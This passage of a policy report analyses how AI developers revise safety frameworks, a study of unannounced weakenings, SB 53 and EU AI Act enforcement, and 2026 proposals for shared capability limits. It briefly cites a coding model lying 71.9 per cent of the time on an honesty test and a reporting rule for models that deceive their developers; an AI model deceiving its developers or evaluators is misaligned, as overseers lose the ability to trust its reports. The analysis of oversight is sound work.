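On balance, the reports add useful information, and they are due every few months, whereas a pause might never have been required. But they do not replace the default of stopping. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would have paused, which makes the loss look smaller but also implies that the original promise may not have constrained the company much.

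### Are companies quieter about weakening a promise?

Among revisions with an account, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent on the strict reading, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. By Zhu's test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The test treats every change as independent, but the same people probably wrote about all the changes in a given revision.

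The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, under which companies left out 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings entirely. But when they weakened something, they more often mentioned the subject without making the direction of the change clear, as Microsoft did with its reviews.

Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind. All 23 weakenings in its two revisions were silent on the strict reading, compared with six of its 17 strengthenings. At the other companies, 65 per cent of weakenings and 59 per cent of strengthenings were silent, a gap of only six points. It is too early to call this an industry-wide pattern, but it is worth testing on future revisions.

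### Claude models as coders

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, produced the first classification of all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. No human coded the documents independently of Zhu.

Zhu later ran the same model three more times, and for 249 entries, at least one run differed from the existing classification. After Zhu re-examined these entries and compared them with a further blind coding, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, because most of the affected changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced.

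Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 entries. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on announcement was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The strict rate and the finding that companies announce weakenings less openly both depend on that distinction. The 75 per cent figure is more reliable because it does not depend on it.

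An Anthropic model might also be lenient towards Anthropic. The results don't show obvious favouritism, since the model coded 93 per cent of the traced changes in version 3.0 as weakenings, and leaving Anthropic out would lower the overall share from 75 to 67 per cent. Bias is still possible, because an impartial coder might have been harsher. Repeating the test with another company's model would be inexpensive, but human coders would be better.

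Some of the classifications would be debatable no matter who made them. Zhu recorded Anthropic's pause commitment as silently weakened in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training until certain security measures were in place, and a careful reader could compare the 2023 promise with that passage instead and judge the change to be smaller.

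### Other evidence on the same revisions

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have replied to the study, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Zhu published the documents, coding rules and classifications, so anyone who doubts an entry could check it.

Stelling and colleagues found weakening at xAI and Google DeepMind, which supports Zhu's results. Their findings are not a fully independent check, because Zhu used some of their examples to set the coding rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute index judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They agree with Zhu about the direction of change, but their judgment doesn't show how much of it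 was silent.

There is also no comparison with other industries. Banks or drug companies may describe changes to their internal policies more fully than AI developers do, or less fully. Until someone measures this, no one can say whether 64 per cent is unusual.

### Silence, concealment and practice

Zhu does not claim that the companies hid anything. The people who write a changelog tend to describe the revision by theme, as they understood it, and can easily overlook individual commitments that changed. Zhu argues that such oversights would explain uneven accounts but not why weakenings are harder to find. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits sociologists' descriptions of organisations that present a formal structure to outsiders while behaving differently inside. But most of the gap comes from one company, so the evidence for this second explanation is thin.

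Changes are harder to conceal when a company leaves old versions online, because anyone can compare the texts. Anthropic has kept every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy available, but it has withdrawn the first three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes to that framework but can't check it against the earlier texts.

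Comparing texts reveals even less about practice. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people believed Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it had never been meant to do so. Anthropic weakened the text in May 2025 by excluding such insiders from the standard, but the change may have made no difference to the work of staff who had always assumed the lower standard.

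Evidence about developers' conduct has to come from other sources. Watchtower, a public tracker run by The Midas Project, covers violations of safety policies as well as changes to them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments seem not to hold when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog, so it is more likely to notice broken promises than kept ones.

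## What California and the European Union require when a framework changes

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond bad publicity. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful for a large developer to do so. In the European Union, officials gained the power in August 2026 to enforce safety duties that developers can meet by following a code of practice. But companies still write their own frameworks and can change them.

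That is roughly what one would expect from the politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed. The ones that passed were more modest and matched what the industry already did.

### California's duty to follow the framework

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The law requires developers to describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard, so a company that uses outside testers only when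 it chooses can probably comply by describing that practice.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the company is the first to judge whether a change needs explaining.

A company posts its framework on its own website, and no California authority can refuse it, however weak it is. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, or making a materially false statement about its compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. For the smallest company the law covers, that maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million,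 according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Before acting, the Attorney General must also learn that a company has broken a promise. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group is right that the state has no inspectors, but companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, though the law defines these narrowly. When nobody is hurt, a company must report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face only if the harm is catastrophic or the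 model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information. The law forbids companies from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. If such an employee is dismissed and shows that the report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

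California legislators also removed a stronger check, so the law as passed does not require audits. An earlier draft required independent firms to audit every year whether companies were following their frameworks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, that requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

### Revising the framework first

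Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that gives dangerous answers to more than 5 per cent of test questions, and a new model scores 8 per cent. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and may have to pay a penalty. If it first raises the limit to 10 per cent, the model passes. The company then has 30 days to publish the new limit and a justification, perhaps that the old limit was too cautious, but the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

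The Attorney General could still argue that a company is bound by the version the public could read. The law does not specify which version applies when a company has changed its framework but not yet published the change, so a court might agree. A dishonest justification for the change could also count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company can avoid both arguments by publishing the new version before it releases the model and giving its real reason for the change.

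A case from the months before the law took effect shows the kind of promise it could apply to. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the MASK honesty test, according to The Midas Project. A week earlier, xAI had set a limit of less than 50 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

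If SB 53 had been in force, the Attorney General could have compared the first score with the published number and asked a court to decide whether xAI's exception was genuine. xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, so there is no longer a published number to compare scores with. This makes the company harder to sue, and SB 53 allowed the change as long as xAI published its reasons.

### What the AI Office receives

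The research centre CSET describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with binding rules in the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Zhu explains that each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and that the company must give the update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days.

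The AI Office therefore learns of a change sooner than the public in California does, and it may also see more of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both laws, is described in its own text as a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU. If a promise appears only in the full version, the AI Office can tell when OpenAI weakens it, but outsiders cannot. Zhu points out that the Office already has the information it needs to measure how completely every signatory describes its revisions.

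The Code does not give the AI Office a veto over an update. The Commission has stronger powers over models under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These fines are for breaking the Act, and a company's breach of its own framework matters mainly as evidence that it did so. Revising the framework first is therefore a weaker defence than in California, because the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks say. But companies set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. If a company loosened those criteria, officials would have to show that the new ones no longer met the Act's general duties, which is much harder than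 comparing a test score with a published limit.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office's powers began in 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, was one of the first major models released after those powers began. As of early December, neither the AI Office nor California's Attorney General appears to have announced a penalty or a formal case over a broken or weakened safety framework. This is weak evidence of how either authority will behave, because the European powers were only four months old and investigations often begin in private.

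xAI's June revision would be a straightforward place for California to start. By then the document was xAI's framework under SB 53, so the duty to justify changes plainly applied to it. The 30 days ran out at the end of July, and Zhu had still found no explanation by September. Unless a justification exists that Zhu missed, xAI seems to have broken the law. It could argue that the modification was not material, but that would be difficult when one of the deleted numbers had decided whether the company could release a model.

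A missing justification is also unusually easy to prove because anyone can look for it, whereas proving that a company ignored an internal test result would require documents or a witness.

When companies do give reasons, the reasons can be brief. Anthropic changed its compliance framework in March 2026 and recorded that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That explanation probably counts as a justification under SB 53, but it does not show whether any tier became stricter or looser, and Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text. Rules this easy to satisfy may help explain why Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes after January 2026.

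### OpenAI's two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document in response to the new laws. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and designated it the framework SB 53 requires. The older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond legal requirements, and in the new document OpenAI applies "relevant parts of that approach" to particular regulations.

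| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous hacking abilities | Critical level | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| What follows at that level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category since 2025 | Covered, but "exploratory" and without defined tiers |
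| Changes to the document | Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision | Legal staff oversee the process, and two boards receive material updates "for oversight" |

OpenAI carried the threshold over into the legal document but left out the rule to halt development. The closest passage allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, so one can only infer that development should otherwise stop.

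Ten weeks after publishing this document, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Its partial pause may not have satisfied the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt, but the Attorney General may have had no power to challenge it. The legal document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk" before release, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. A prosecutor would have had to prove that this judgment departed from the framework, so the decision is left to the company.

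A court might treat at least part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding, even though OpenAI has a separate compliance document for SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework also fits that description. OpenAI states that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance document, so a company that publicly promised to halt while privately planning to continue could break the law wherever it had made the promise.

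### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". It had endorsed SB 53, and argued that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". About two months after publishing the framework, it dropped its general commitment to pause.

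Anthropic removed the pause openly, so the removal doesn't contradict that argument. But it was open by choice. Anthropic had kept the policy containing the pause separate from the document covering its legal duties, and under that division SB 53 did not require it to justify the change. The Midas Project calls Anthropic's revision the most important recent case because it reveals a failure that current laws cannot address. That is a fair criticism of SB 53, which lets a company remove a promise from its legal framework as long as it explains the removal.

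Some of Anthropic's commitments did carry over into its compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to developing plans for auditing its security, which it expected to include independent checks of its risk assessment, sample audits of whether controls worked, and attacks by "industry-renowned" experts. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, only the compliance framework covered the subject, providing that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Unlike the old passage, this sentence is backed by a penalty, but it is so general that a company would find it hard to violate.

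Anthropic's legal compliance framework also covers some risks for which its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. In a July 2026 summary of its commitments, Anthropic lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks that the compliance framework assesses. The first of these includes the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos.

Anthropic's legal compliance framework has followed its voluntary policy on the threshold for automated research. Anthropic changed the definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy in April 2026 and revised the matching tier of the compliance framework in June. When the policy changed again in July, the company revised the tier 16 days later. Both times it needed only to edit a second document, although a legally enforceable threshold could have discouraged it from moving the voluntary one.

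Legal minimums can lead a developer to weaken a voluntary promise. Microsoft halved the frequency of its framework discussions in 2026, and Zhu records that the reason given in its changelog was "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept its old schedule under either set of rules.

### The laws' own deferred decisions

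Both laws leave decisions for later, and some of those dates have already arrived.

| Decision or duty | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice ready | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Took effect on time |
| EU guidelines on which uses count as high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Missed |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 |
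| EU enforcement against providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Began on time |
| First review of definitions in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| First full evaluation of the AI Act | 2 August 2029 | Not yet due |

The postponement of the high-risk duties shows that even a strong default can be overridden. The duties were due to apply in August 2026 unless legislators changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, largely because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Officials and standards bodies had missed their own deadlines. There is a reasonable case for the delay, since it is unfair to penalise a company for failing to meet a standard nobody has written. But a date in a statute can then move for much the same reason as a date in a safety framework. The rules for the most capable models kept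 their timetable, perhaps because the code of practice, though late, was finished before those rules took effect.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Those reviews concern how people use AI, so even if they happened promptly, they would have little effect on developers' safety frameworks.

The decision about which models the laws cover is more relevant. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that number by delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. They seldom object to delegated acts, so the change would probably take effect. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used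 this power.

California set its threshold ten times higher than the European Union's and made it harder to change. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that updates may be necessary because better training methods let companies build more capable models with less computing power, and some models below the threshold already raise concerns. For example, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell outside the law, but US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

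The Department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and legislators must pass a new law to make them. If they do nothing, the old definition stays in force, even if it no longer covers the models it was meant for. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must also report each year on whistleblower complaints, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. These reports will give the first official figures on how often people report problems under SB 53, but the law requires both offices to leave out anything that would identify the companies.

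## Why a developer keeps or drops a promise when it falls due

California and the European Union can punish a developer for breaking some of its promises, but both leave it largely free to rewrite its framework first. Whether the developer keeps a promise therefore depends mainly on what it wants when the promise falls due. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in governments, and have explained how someone can make a promise sincerely and later have good reasons to drop it.

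### The best plan to announce and the best plan to carry out

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. A government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People can foresee that, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees.

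Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The announcement is useful because it can influence where people build. Once they have built, it can no longer do so, and the government has no reason to stick to the plan. Kydland and Prescott show that making the best decision at each moment generally gives a worse overall result than following the best plan. The results are the same only if people's early choices do not respond to the later policy or do not affect the outcome.

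A developer can drop a promise without acting in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem of keeping to an earlier plan arises even in a society where every household has the same tastes.

A developer that promises to stop at a capability threshold is in a similar position to the government. The promise is most useful while the threshold is far away, when it may persuade legislators to hold off, safety researchers to join the company or rivals to promise the same. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has had most of these benefits and faces the cost of stopping. Like the people who build on the flood plain, investors and customers can increase that cost if they expect the company to go ahead,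 because they pay for data centres and plan products around the next model.

Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are simple, so that any departure is obvious, and slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass rules for taxes and the money supply that took effect only after two years. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a company change its framework first and publish the new version up to 30 days later. A developer could instead promise to announce any loosening six months before it takes effect. That would make it harder to loosen a rule for a model that was almost ready for release.

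### Promises with stated exceptions

Rules that are slow to change can be dangerous in an emergency, and Kydland and Prescott allowed for faster changes in "emergency situations". Economists who later worked on escape clauses argued that a rule with stated exceptions can be more credible than a rigid one. If a company promises to pause whatever happens, people can think of a case in which it would not, such as a hostile state being close to finishing a far more dangerous system. They may then doubt the promise in ordinary cases too, because the company has not said in advance which cases are exceptions.

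The gold standard is a common example. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed at the old price in 1821. People could accept the suspension as an exception because the war was obvious and the government eventually returned to the rule.

An exception therefore works best when it covers unusual events and outsiders can check whether it applies. Anthropic's 2023 exception for an "extreme emergency" was close to the wartime model. Its 2024 exception for rivals with weaker protections was harder to check and covered something quite likely in a competitive industry. OpenAI's exception for rivals is better designed because OpenAI must announce when it uses it. xAI gave itself an exception with no conditions when it changed "would" to "may".

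### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a company cares only about cost. It keeps a promise when:

Cost of delay < chance of being caught breaking the promise × loss if caught

A hypothetical company has promised not to release a model until its safeguards pass a test. The safeguards fail, and fixing them would take two months and cost $300 million in lost sales. The company could release the model anyway and hope that nobody finds out, or it could first rewrite the framework so that the model complies. The figures below are imaginary.

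| Way of avoiding the delay | Chance that outsiders notice | Loss if they do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the promise | 50% | $1,000 million | $500 million |
| Rewrite it and announce the change | 100% | $150 million | $150 million |
| Rewrite it without mentioning the change | 40% | $200 million | $80 million |

If the company could not change the text of its promise, it would wait, because waiting costs $300 million and breaking the promise costs $500 million. But announcing a change costs only $150 million, so the company rewrites the promise and releases the model. If it is willing to leave the change out of its changelog, the promise protects the public only when waiting would cost the company less than $80 million.

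Rewriting a promise lowers the loss because the company has not broken its word. Critics have to argue that the new rule is worse, which is harder than pointing to a violation. Leaving the change unmentioned also lowers the chance that anyone notices, and Zhu's study suggests that readers would often miss such changes, whether or not a company meant to hide them. OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. A developer that kept such a promise for every commitment in its framework would give up the option in the table with the smallest loss.

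Fines can change the result, but only if they are large and apply to the option the company would choose. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would add $500,000 to the expected loss in the first row. It would add nothing to the second row if the company published the change and justified it. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. That is large enough to matter, but officials would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act and not merely its own framework.

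It is also hard to estimate how much a developer loses by delaying. OpenAI published some unusually useful figures after it moved Astra into stricter security environments in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined total, which fell by only about 2 per cent.

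A company that holds back one model may lose less than it fears, because it can use the chips for other work. That should make such promises easier to keep. But for the same reason, restricting one model may do little to slow the company's research overall.

### Concern, staff and accidents

Real companies have motives other than avoiding the consequences of breaking a promise. Some of their leaders are evidently worried about what they are building. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. It is hard to see how such a warning would help OpenAI sell its products.

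But sincere concern does not always lead a company to wait. Pachocki published the essay three days after OpenAI released Astra. In it, he also argues for continuing, because the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Someone who believes the world is safer with their company in front can be very worried and still oppose a pause.

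Staff can put pressure on a company because they are expensive to replace and can leave for a rival. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the danger of AI research accelerating beyond human control. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces an early estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. By 4 August the letter had more than 1,300 signatures (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

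The letter shows that concern is widespread, but it is weak evidence that staff can hold an employer to a promise. Its signatories asked the US government, not the companies, to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so employees did not have to defy their managers to support it.

Fear of an accident may have a stronger effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In the imaginary example, suppose a two-month delay would lower the chance of a serious accident from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and such an accident would cost the company $10 billion. The delay would then save the company an expected $200 million in accident costs.

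That $200 million alone would not justify a delay costing $300 million, and neither would the $150 million loss from openly rewriting the promise. Together they come to $350 million, so the company waits. A promise can therefore affect the decision even when it is too weak to stop the company by itself, but an outsider who saw only the delay could not tell how much of it was due to the promise.

The company also counts only its own losses. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage to everyone else, the same two-month delay would be worth another $2 billion to the public. A delay can therefore be well worthwhile for society even when it would lose the company money.

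### How far the comparison with Parliament holds

Parliament's very low rejection rate doesn't show how often a developer's board or safety panel should refuse, because most instruments are routine, while capability thresholds are few and each concerns a possible catastrophe. As the catch-rate calculation for Parliament showed, a low number of refusals is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad decisions there were to catch.

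A board also has some advantages over Parliament as a reviewer. It can spend days on one model, whereas MPs usually debate an affirmative instrument only briefly. It can ask for changes before it decides, while neither House can usually amend an instrument.

The outside pressures on companies also differ from those on governments. Both have to deal with the press and the courts, but a government does not lose business to a rival when a rule is two months late. A developer can lose staff and customers if it behaves recklessly, and it can also lose customers if it is slow. These pressures could make a company more or less careful than a government, and the parliamentary record cannot show which.

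The comparison is more useful on independence. A board that approves a revision is approving a change that benefits the company it is responsible for running. Government MPs have a similar conflict of interest, but they share the chamber with an opposition that wants to expose the government's mistakes in public, and a board has no equivalent. A company can also rewrite the rules its reviewers are supposed to apply, whereas a minister needs new legislation to change how instruments are reviewed.

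The American evidence on independence applies best to AI developers because it does not depend on how important the rules were. Congress refused far more often after the White House changed party. Developers' boards do not change sides this way, so they would probably refuse less often than an independent reviewer facing the same decisions.

The evidence on defaults also applies to AI developers, because what happens when someone does nothing matters for grave decisions as well as routine ones. British departments often missed reviews when lateness had no consequence, and xAI missed its own deadline in similar circumstances.

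Board independence has become more important because the US government now relies on it. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

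### Competition as the reason for loosening promises

Competition is the main reason developers give for loosening their promises. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its general commitment to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both made allowances for the risks that rivals' models pose.

Competition is a plausible reason for a company to drop its promise. Suppose $250 million of the $300 million cost of delay in the example is sales that rivals would take. If the rivals had to wait too, the delay would cost only $50 million. That is less than the expected loss from even an unannounced rewrite, so the company would keep its promise.

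Competition is also a convenient excuse for dropping a promise, since outsiders seldom know how close a rival is. But OpenAI has accepted a competitive disadvantage to support its argument for common rules. In November 2026 it published internal measurements of its models' progress, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

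Developers that share a limit still have a reason to break it, because one that goes ahead while the others wait can win their customers. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would do better by cooperating. Developers therefore need to know that someone will check their rivals and that breaking the limit will do the violator more harm than good. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, noted that agreements between competitors to slow down may also raise antitrust problems.

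### The 2026 calls for shared limits

On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In the staff letter that followed in late July, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

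In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had urged developers to agree on shared safety principles. Its proposals became more demanding in September 2026, when Pachocki wrote in an essay that promises such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy should become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Pachocki hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until these bars existed.

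Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI was also prepared to work on voluntary standards with other companies, whether or not governments supported them.

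On 22 November Pachocki suggested using perplexity to measure a common limit. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities when models reached a score of about 0.68 to 0.70 on a logarithmic scale. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

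This would be a strong default, since development beyond the limit would stop unless someone showed that the milestone had been reached. But perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The second model looks much more advanced although it predicts no better. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard.

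A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages. A limit based on perplexity alone could have missed most of that progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that a developer could probably worsen its score deliberately while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Pachocki also referred to "other measurements", which could address both problems, but the proposal does not specify them.

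Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should surpass humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

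| Proposal | What it asks for | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Tools for slowing development if necessary | When to use them, and who decides |
| Pachocki, 6 September | Mandatory safety bars | How high to set them, and which bodies enforce them |
| Lehane, 9 September | National rules and shared standards for slowing or stopping | The point at which development must slow or stop |
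| Pachocki, 22 November | A common limit and a milestone for passing it | The value of the limit, and the milestone |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | A series of limits that can loosen over time | The first limit, who checks compliance, and the penalty for breaking it |

All five proposals leave the most important decision for later, with good reason. The developers have to negotiate the numbers, and a limit that one company chose alone might favour its own models. OpenAI also argues that society, not the companies, must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

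Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the November proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is accurate for now, because until developers agree on a first limit and on someone to check it, no company can break the proposal, and none has to change its plans because of it. The criticism is unfair to the proposal's aim, though, since a shared limit at which developers stop by default would be stronger than most existing frameworks.
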